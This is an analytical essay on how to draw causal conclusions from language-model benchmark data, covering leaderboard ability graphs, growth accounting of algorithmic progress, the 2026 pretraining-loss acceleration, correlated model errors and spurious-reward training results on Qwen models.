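The published graph covers four base models. The researchers left out Qwen2-7B, the fifth base model with similar components, because the fit was better without it. The first ability follows the mixed tasks of BBH and also depends heavily on MMLU-Pro, and they interpret it as general capability. They interpret the second, which follows IFEval, as instruction following, and the third as advanced mathematics.

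The inexactness of 0.04 does not show that the fitted sources are independent, as the model requires. For Llama-3-8B, the inexactness is only 0.03, but the fitted sources for instruction following and mathematics still have a correlation of about 0.39. We would expect this if some teams are better than others at improving both.

The label "instruction following" is also questionable. The formula for the second ability gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77, so the arrow from instruction following to mathematics partly connects the MATH score to itself. Fine-tuning that improves only mathematics must also leave the second ability unchanged, so if MATH rises by 10 points, IFEval has to fall by about 8, ignoring small changes on the other benchmarks. Some mathematics training may have this side effect, but a pure measure of instruction following wouldn't require it.

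For the first ability, BBH scores rise with pretraining compute, and fine-tuned models score slightly lower than pretrained ones on average. Jin and colleagues therefore advise developers with enough money to scale up pretraining, because the gains in general ability should carry over to more specialised skills. In a later study of capability boundaries, published as Zhang and colleagues, the same four researchers found that only the first of three principal components rises clearly with compute.

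But the graph comes from comparing models with the same pretraining compute, so it can't show what more pretraining would do. Fine-tuning on BBH was meant to raise the first ability, but it barely improved scores even on the same questions, so no experiment has tested the arrows that start from general ability.

### How stable the graph is

In a sensitivity analysis, the researchers added two more bases, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose principal components resemble those of the original four. The second and third abilities kept their meaning, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. ICA finds both patterns, and the algorithm can use either as the first ability with about the same error. One possible reason is that the new bases have only 65 and 94 models, while each of the original four has more than 150.

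This undermines the first half of the conclusion, that general ability improves instruction following. According to the theory, the first ability is the only one that cannot be mixed with another, so it should have been the most stable. The researchers consider the arrow from instruction following to mathematics stable because it stayed positive for all six bases, but its weight fell by more than half for the two original Llama bases, to 0.12 and 0.14.

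Another check is less reassuring about this arrow. To see what happens when fine-tuning goes well, the researchers removed models that scored worse on average than their own base. They report the same overall pattern, but the inexactness rose to 0.13. The arrow's weight became −0.36 and −0.33 for the Llama bases, 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B. The filter may have caused the negative values. A model that gained little in mathematics stays in the data only if it did well elsewhere, which pushes the association between abilities downward. But the models on the full leaderboard are also a selected group, so selection may have affected the positive weights there too.

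The method also produced graphs that are hard to believe. On three mathematics subjects from MMLU, it put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, which the researchers call counterintuitive. That graph's inexactness was 0.02, lower than the main graph's 0.04. On the leaderboard's first version, the order ran from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics, with an inexactness of about 0.03. A low value therefore doesn't show that a graph is correct. To interpret the main graph's value, we would need to know how low an inexactness the search can reach on scores with no causal structure.

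### Testing the arrow by fine-tuning

The best evidence for the arrow from instruction following to mathematics would be an experiment that improves instruction following and measures the change in mathematics. Jin and colleagues ran such an experiment by fine-tuning four base models on GPT-4's responses to the IFEval prompts. The table shows scores in percent. Its last column gives the MATH gain that the graph implies, which is the measured rise in instruction following multiplied by the arrow's weight.

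| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after | Implied MATH gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 | not in the graph |

Jin and colleagues regard the improvement on MATH as support for the arrow, and point out that it is larger for Qwen than for Llama, as the graph predicts. But MATH scores improved for only two of the four models, and by less than half the implied amount. Llama-3-8B improved much more on IFEval than either Qwen model but did not improve on MATH.

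The benchmark has 1,324 problems, so a 3-point difference between two scores near 30% could easily be due to chance. The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers trained and tested on the same prompts, so the models may plausibly have become good at IFEval's own prompts without becoming much better at following instructions in general. If so, the second ability rose by less than the scores suggest, and the implied gains are too high. This explanation defends the graph, but it also makes the experiment a poor test, because a missing gain on MATH would no longer count against the graph.

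The experiment also has no control group. Fine-tuning on any set of short, well-written GPT-4 answers might have raised Qwen's MATH score, whether or not the prompts tested instruction following. Qwen is a risky choice for this test because its mathematics scores have also improved after reinforcement learning that did little for other models.

The researchers also cite ordinary instruction-tuned models, which score much higher on MATH than their base models. For Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the score rises from 29% to 55%. They excluded models specialised for mathematics, but general instruction data often contains mathematics problems, so the comparison doesn't separate learning to follow instructions from learning mathematics.

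### Answer format or mathematical skill

A model could also gain on MATH just by presenting its answers better. The leaderboard originally required each answer to end with a fixed phrase. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the leaderboard's software marked correct answers wrong if they didn't follow this format and misread some that did. After Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with a better answer checker, the average score rose by 4.66 points, and Qwen models' scores more than doubled.

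In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so far below its own base on MATH. The leaderboard's staff replied that it wasn't using the required answer format, which it was supposed to copy from examples in the prompt. They had noticed that models with too much instruction tuning were losing the ability to copy a format this way. Under the old scoring, instruction tuning could therefore lower a model's MATH score without making it worse at mathematics.

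The old scoring probably didn't affect the published graph. Jin and colleagues used 4,576 models, more than the leaderboard had when Hugging Face rescored it, so their copy of the data appears to date from after the change. They also checked that they could reproduce the leaderboard's scores for base models in their own tests.

But better scoring doesn't remove every effect of format. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) graded the same MATH-500 answers in two ways, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Instruction-tuned Llama3-70B led its base model by 7.2 points with a standard grader and by 3.6 with Math-Verify. For Qwen3-14B, the base model led by 10.8 points with the standard grader and by 0.8 with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues generated answers differently for base and tuned models,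 so these gaps don't measure the effect of tuning, but the change in each gap between graders is due entirely to grading.

Format could also explain why only the Qwen models improved in the fine-tuning experiment, because better presentation helps only when a model already has the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by about a fifth, from 23% to 28%. The same proportional gain would take Llama-3-8B from 5% to 6%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. It would take Gemma-2-9B from 13% to almost 16%, but that model's score fell slightly. We would expect much the same results if instruction following helped a model use mathematics it already knows, so the experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

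Jin and colleagues partly accept the format explanation. They suggest that instruction following helps with MATH because the problems require correct formatting and careful reading, and they warn that a higher MATH score may not mean better mathematical reasoning. The arrow could then represent a real effect on the score but little or no effect on mathematical skill.

Research on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, also gives reason to doubt a simple progression from instruction following to mathematics. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between the two abilities in such models. It reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved instruction following while reasoning performance held steady. If better instruction following generally improved reasoning, one would expect reasoning performance to have risen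 too. These models were trained differently from most models on the leaderboard, so the result limits how far the graph applies but does not refute it for its four base models.

A better experiment would fine-tune each base model on two equally large sets of GPT-4 answers, only one of which teaches the model to follow precise instructions. Neither set would contain mathematics or prompts from IFEval. If the instruction-trained models did better on MATH only with a strict grader, the benefit would come from how they format answers. If they still did better when people checked the final answers by hand, instruction following would have improved their mathematical ability, or at least their use of it.

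## Dividing progress over time between compute, algorithms and data

Besides fine-tuning their models, developers improve them by using more compute every year, inventing better training methods and collecting better data. Researchers use benchmark scores to estimate how much each of these has contributed. Their usual method is growth accounting, which economists developed to explain why countries grow richer. Economists estimate how much growth extra workers and machines would have produced alone, and attribute the rest to better technology.

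For AI models the equation is

capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b.

Here k is the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds when the rest of the recipe stays the same, and b is the capability due to everything else. AI researchers usually call the rise in b over time algorithmic progress.

Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a year while compute grows fourfold, which is 0.6 factors of ten. The division then depends on k:

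| | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from compute | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Yearly rise in the remainder | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Growth in compute with the same effect as the remainder | 2.5-fold | 25-fold |

The last row converts the remainder into compute by dividing it by k. When k is 1, the remainder of 0.4 becomes 0.4 factors of ten, or 2.5-fold. When k is 0.5, the remainder of 0.7 becomes 1.4 factors of ten, or 25-fold. Halving k therefore makes the estimated efficiency gain ten times as large.

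### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Fitting the equation to every model on a leaderboard, with b rising steadily with release date, cannot determine k if compute grows at a constant rate. Log compute then also rises in a straight line with time. In the example, any value of k fits perfectly as long as the remainder rises by 1 − 0.6k a year. Real compute growth has been fairly regular. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year.

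Only models that depart from the trend make it possible to separate the two. If a model from 2025 used a typical 2023 amount of compute and still beat the models of 2023, something besides compute must have improved. But the quality of developers' methods may influence how much compute they use. If developers with efficient methods tend to use less compute, the fit underestimates k and attributes too much progress to algorithms. If they instead use more compute because a method looks promising, the fit overestimates k and attributes too little progress to algorithms.

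The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used data on hundreds of models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the paper concluded that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also cite Whitfill's later argument that correcting for the link between compute and efficiency could reduce this estimate about tenfold.

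### Estimating k within model families

Ho and colleagues used the capability scale that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated k within model families, which keeps algorithms and data nearly constant. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. They then subtracted k × log compute from each model's capability to get its b, and measured how fast b rose among the most capable models of their time. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, because the recorded compute doesn't include the larger model's.

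They used natural logarithms, so their k is the gain from multiplying compute by about 2.72. It averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6,

which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so the remainder accounts for slightly more than half of that progress.

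The answer differs greatly between the three families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so they give a range of 1 to 50, where 1 means no gain. The estimate also depends on which models they track over time. The central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they tracked the models with the highest b instead of those with the highest capability.

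Comparing models within a family comes close to an experiment on compute, so it is a much better way to estimate k than an industry-wide trend. But the method applies Meta's k to every other developer's models. The intervals reflect how unevenly b rises over time and treat k as known, so they don't account for how OpenAI's or Google's models might gain more or less from compute than Meta's do. Since all the Llama 2 models were trained on the same number of tokens, that family shows only what a developer gains by adding parameters, whereas developers who scale up usually add tokens too.

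### What the remainder contains

The remainder, called "algorithmic progress", includes anything that raises scores without raising the recorded compute, so it covers better data as well as better training methods. Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of better data experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

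At the largest budget, the newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. A formula that added one effect for the data and another for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

Patel and Han chose the combinations themselves, so their result supports a causal claim about small models trained on public data. The claim may not hold for large models. They point out that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity, and that many recipe improvements matter mainly because they stop very large training runs from breaking down. Developers of some newer datasets train a filter to select text that improves performance. If they judge performance by similar benchmarks, part of the 12-fold gain may come from better preparation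 for tests.

Test preparation can raise the remainder in other ways too. If developers train models on more questions in a benchmark's format each year, scores will rise at the same compute, and growth accounting will count the gain as algorithmic progress.

Post-training is probably a larger part of the remainder for recent models. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Better pretraining can hardly explain the 22-point difference, much of which Lorica attributes to reinforcement learning.

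Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from the other changes that came with it. According to Epoch AI, within the same few months developers also began to use more compute when running models, and models began to write out their reasoning. Progress sped up around that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted settings. If so, the faster progress on the other measures came partly from practice on particular kinds of tasks.

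Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. It can use a great deal of compute, and if the recorded compute figure covers only pretraining, growth accounting will count the benefit of the reinforcement learning compute as algorithmic progress.

### Rebuilding the gain from single innovations

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by training small Transformers, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the gains from single ablations can therefore overstate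 their combined effect.

This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the researchers looked for innovations whose benefit grows with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each type. As compute C increased, the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformers and C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer without several improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements help by a similar factor at every scale.

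The other scale-dependent innovation was a rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on parameters. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas rather than by training models. They assumed that developers had followed the old rule and then the new one, though they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

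They then extrapolated from experiments at around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs that they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between parameters and tokens | 3.7 |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6 |

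The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain, because extrapolating over so many factors of ten greatly magnifies a small error in an exponent. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the fit at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The top of that range is above the historical estimate of 22,000, so the extrapolation can't show whether any of the historical estimate is left unexplained.

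The scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these checks. But the comparison depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and they acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might narrow the gap. Because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, they also did not test the effect of datasets, which Patel and Han found to be the larger influence since 2019.

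### How gains that grow with scale mislead a time trend

In a hypothetical example, an old and a new design perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Each tenfold increase in compute beyond that adds 0.5 units of capability with the old design and 0.6 with the new one. At 10²² FLOPs, the new design has gained 1.2 units. The old design would need 10^22.4 FLOPs to match it, so the new one is 2.5 times as efficient. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the new design has gained 3 units. The old design would need 10²⁶ FLOPs to match that, so the new one is ten times as efficient.

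If compute grows fourfold a year, getting from 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOPs takes five years. Efficiency rises by about 32% a year relative to the old design but not at all relative to the new one, although nobody has invented anything new in that time. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

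A trend over time can therefore make an old invention look like continuing progress. The trend would also mislead anyone forecasting what happens if compute stops growing, because this part of the progress would stop too.

There is also no single correct way to divide the credit for such gains. Suppose a developer moves from the old design at 10²² FLOPs to the new one at 10²⁵, which raises capability from 1 unit to 3. More compute alone would have added 1.5 units, and the new design alone would have added 0.2. The other 0.3 requires both. Growth accounting credits that 0.3 to algorithms if it uses the old design's k of 0.5, and to compute if it uses the new design's k of 0.6. Ho and colleagues assume that k doesn't change as algorithms improve, and say that they have too little data to test this.

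A developer can measure the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on extra compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates the method with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the newer model, which suggests that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3.3-fold. The company then trains a model with its 2026 algorithms but only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

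Davidson expects scale to inflate companies' own figures only slightly, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The historical estimates cover a decade in which compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so scale could distort them far more. Outsiders can't compare the old and new algorithms behind closed models, because they have access to neither.

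### The acceleration of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders a measure of progress that leaves out post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The factor is between 4 and 10 depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

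Part of the break could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is equally good. This could have made the trend before 2026 look too flat by hiding real improvement. The new tokenizer would not explain why the loss fell so fast afterwards, since the change happened in 2024.

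If the acceleration is real, outsiders would need to know the compute behind each model to explain it, which leading developers rarely disclose. Suppose loss follows the scaling law L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), where α is 0.05 and the removable part, A × C^(−α), was 2 at the start of 2026. A fall of 0.156 would then take about five times as much compute, which is close to a normal year's growth. If the removable part was only 1, the same fall would take about 30 times as much, and better algorithms or data would be a more likely explanation. A training mixture with more code could also have lowered the loss, because the test sample consists of code.

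The timing of OpenAI's training runs is another possible explanation for why published models improved faster in 2026. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If a company's methods improve steadily but its new pretraining runs disappoint, its loss curve will stay flat and then drop suddenly when a run succeeds. The company can then scale up quickly with the compute it has accumulated. On this account, the research behind the models may not have sped up.

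Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If a general advance in pretraining were the whole explanation, the breaks in trend at the two companies would probably be more similar.

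### Why the capability index did not speed up too

METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. When the rate of progress doubled in simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If METR's check behaves similarly, finding no break is more informative than finding one would have been.

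METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. This skill raises scores on both indices, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it. If pretraining began to contribute more while the overall rate of progress stayed the same, something else must have begun to contribute less, and post-training is the obvious candidate. But a lower loss on OpenAI's code might also overstate how much pretraining improved the skills in the index.

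The period before 2026 is easier to interpret. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while its models became much more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The tokenizer problem makes "nearly all" too strong, but the loss data still gives outsiders good reason to attribute much of the progress to what happened after pretraining. Scores and release dates alone could not have shown this. Dividing the post-pretraining progress between better methods and more reinforcement learning compute would require other data.

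### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

Some researchers attribute faster progress to AI itself, because AI systems now do much of the coding in AI research, but the capability index gives reason for caution. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looks at each company separately and finds that progress roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Commentators usually credit the first acceleration to reinforcement learning for reasoning and the second to AI coding agents. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Two breaks in noisy data can't settle this, but an industry-wide trend can easily combine separate events at different companies.

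METR has estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this with another form of growth accounting, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Research labour includes work by people and AI, and R&D compute is what the company uses for experiments. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its R&D compute, progress also doubles, but labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that including R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

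But Tadepalli also argues that AI gives Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. If AI caused those purchases, the resulting progress is an indirect effect of AI. That progress should count toward AI's contribution in an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, but not in a regulator's analysis of a cap on R&D compute, because the cap would prevent the extra purchases and leave only AI's direct effect on research.

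## Shared training data, shared base models and selective reporting

Most of the methods described so far treat each model on a leaderboard as independent evidence. But developers train on data from the same websites, build on one another's models and copy one another's methods, so their models' scores can be alike for reasons unrelated to the choice under study. This can bias an estimate, so that it would be wrong even with unlimited data, and can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems. It uses "internal validity" for whether an estimate reflects a real causal effect, and "statistical validity" for whether it is reliable given a limited sample.

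### Four ways models become alike

Most developers train on much the same public web, but newer models are more likely to have seen a benchmark's questions, because copies spread online after its release. Equal exposure would shift all the scores together and leave the differences between models correct. With unequal exposure, comparisons of newer and older training methods are biased, because part of the newer models' advantage may come from having seen the questions. Models trained on the same public dataset also share its flaws, so treating them as independent overstates the precision of the results.

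Sharing a base model has the same two effects. A thousand tuned versions of one base give hardly more evidence about its pretraining data than ten do. And if the base combines an unusual feature with high scores, its descendants repeat the combination, which looks like strong evidence that the feature helps. Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines an apparent correlation between the number of distinct sounds in a language and the size of its population. The correlation disappears once the analysis accounts for how the languages are related by descent, so it was probably a by-product of ancestry or geography.

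Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. Suppose laboratory A adds mathematics data to its training and gains ten points. Laboratory B adds none but trains on answers from A's model and gains six. Comparing A with B suggests that the data added four points, although its true effect was ten. The estimate is biased because A's choice also affected B's score, a problem statisticians call interference. If many laboratories train on outputs from A's model, their models also pick up its particular mistakes, and an analysis that treats those models as independent overstates its precision.

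Finally, methods spread between laboratories through papers, open code and staff who change employers. Twenty laboratories may adopt the same bundle of methods within a year. Counting their models as twenty independent tests of any one method overstates the precision of its estimated effect. Bias in that estimate comes from whatever else changed that year, such as a shift towards training data that looks more like the benchmarks. König and colleagues therefore call calendar time a prominent confounder.

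### How many independent models a leaderboard contains

A formula from survey statistics gives the loss of precision. Suppose n models fall into equal groups of m, and any two models in a group have a correlation of r in the part of their scores that the analysis leaves unexplained. Each model then shares variance with its m − 1 relatives, so the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1) × r times what it would be for independent models. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision:

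n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If a leaderboard has 1,500 models, 375 from each of four base models, and the correlation r between models that share a base is 0.5, the sample size must be divided by 1 + 374 × 0.5 = 188. The 1,500 models then carry about as much information as eight independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will report a standard error about 14 times too small, since √188 is 13.7. Adding more fine-tuned models from the same four bases hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 4 / 0.5 = 8. A fifth base would raise the limit to ten.

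This calculation applies to properties that the base model fixes, such as its pretraining data. Relatedness helps when studying a choice that varies among descendants of the same base, such as the tuning method. Subtracting one related model's score from another's cancels what they have in common, and if r is 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have for two unrelated models. The same leaderboard can therefore give fairly precise estimates of the effects of tuning but very imprecise estimates of the effects of pretraining.

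Real groups of models are rarely equal in size, and they contain smaller groups because people tune models that others have already tuned. This produces a tree similar to the one that connects related species in biology. According to *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015), the effective number of species can fall as low as one in extreme cases, and ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow.

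### Models that make the same mistakes

Answers to individual questions show how alike models are in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Among 349 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models from HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

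Shared origins account for only part of this agreement. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, agreement was 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company, but a typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. But errors in the answer key could produce the same pattern, because accurate models would agree on the correct answer and the analysis would count it as a shared mistake.

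On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Comparisons like this could help researchers reconstruct model lineages, which public records often leave incomplete. Jin and colleagues, for example, could trace only about three-quarters of their leaderboard models to an original base. But similar answers can't show which of two models came first, or whether both learned from a third.

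Kim and colleagues' measure ignores how often two models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include this in a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so that a near-tie doesn't count as complete disagreement.

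A high CAPA value doesn't prove that two models had similar training, because even unrelated models tend to fail the hardest questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to separate similarity from difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli measured difficulty by the disagreement among 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Applied to all nine models as one group, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective models. Their majority vote was 22 points less accurate than it would have been with independent errors, and difficulty explained only 7 to 14% of that shortfall. However, the questions that people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

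Other panels of models give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so choosing models from different families removed only part of the dependence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen models that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. An analyst can't use these figures directly as r for a leaderboard, because they describe errors on single questions, while r describes whole benchmark scores and depends on what else the analysis takes into account.

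### Random rewards and the peculiarities of Qwen

Even experiments can mislead researchers if most of them use the same base model. Many studies of reinforcement learning for mathematics used Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models from Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version with various rewards, some deliberately useless. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on the competition problems in MATH-500.

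| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The useless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods and found that both worked consistently on Qwen models but often did nothing for others. Additional studies that use only Qwen don't help show whether a method works on other models.

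Qwen also trains unusually well on noisy rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

#### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit built into GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes the tokens in the better-rewarded answers more likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can change in one step, for example to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 50% reaches the upper limit at 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it never applies. Repeated random updates can therefore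 strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and the rest at most 35% of the time. To test whether code was responsible, the researchers made models begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen's score by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 22, which shows that writing code helps Qwen in particular. But code can't fully explain Qwen's gains from training, because rewarding wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score just as much when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer that used Python.

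*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) argues instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. Training Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems steadily improved its performance when rewards were correct, but not when they were random.

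The completed problems are strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but they don't show that memory caused the gains. The arithmetic experiment is more relevant, though long sums with awkward decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They could raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated benchmarks by scaling the activity of certain neurons. However, they classified questions as leaked if Qwen got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

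#### The replies

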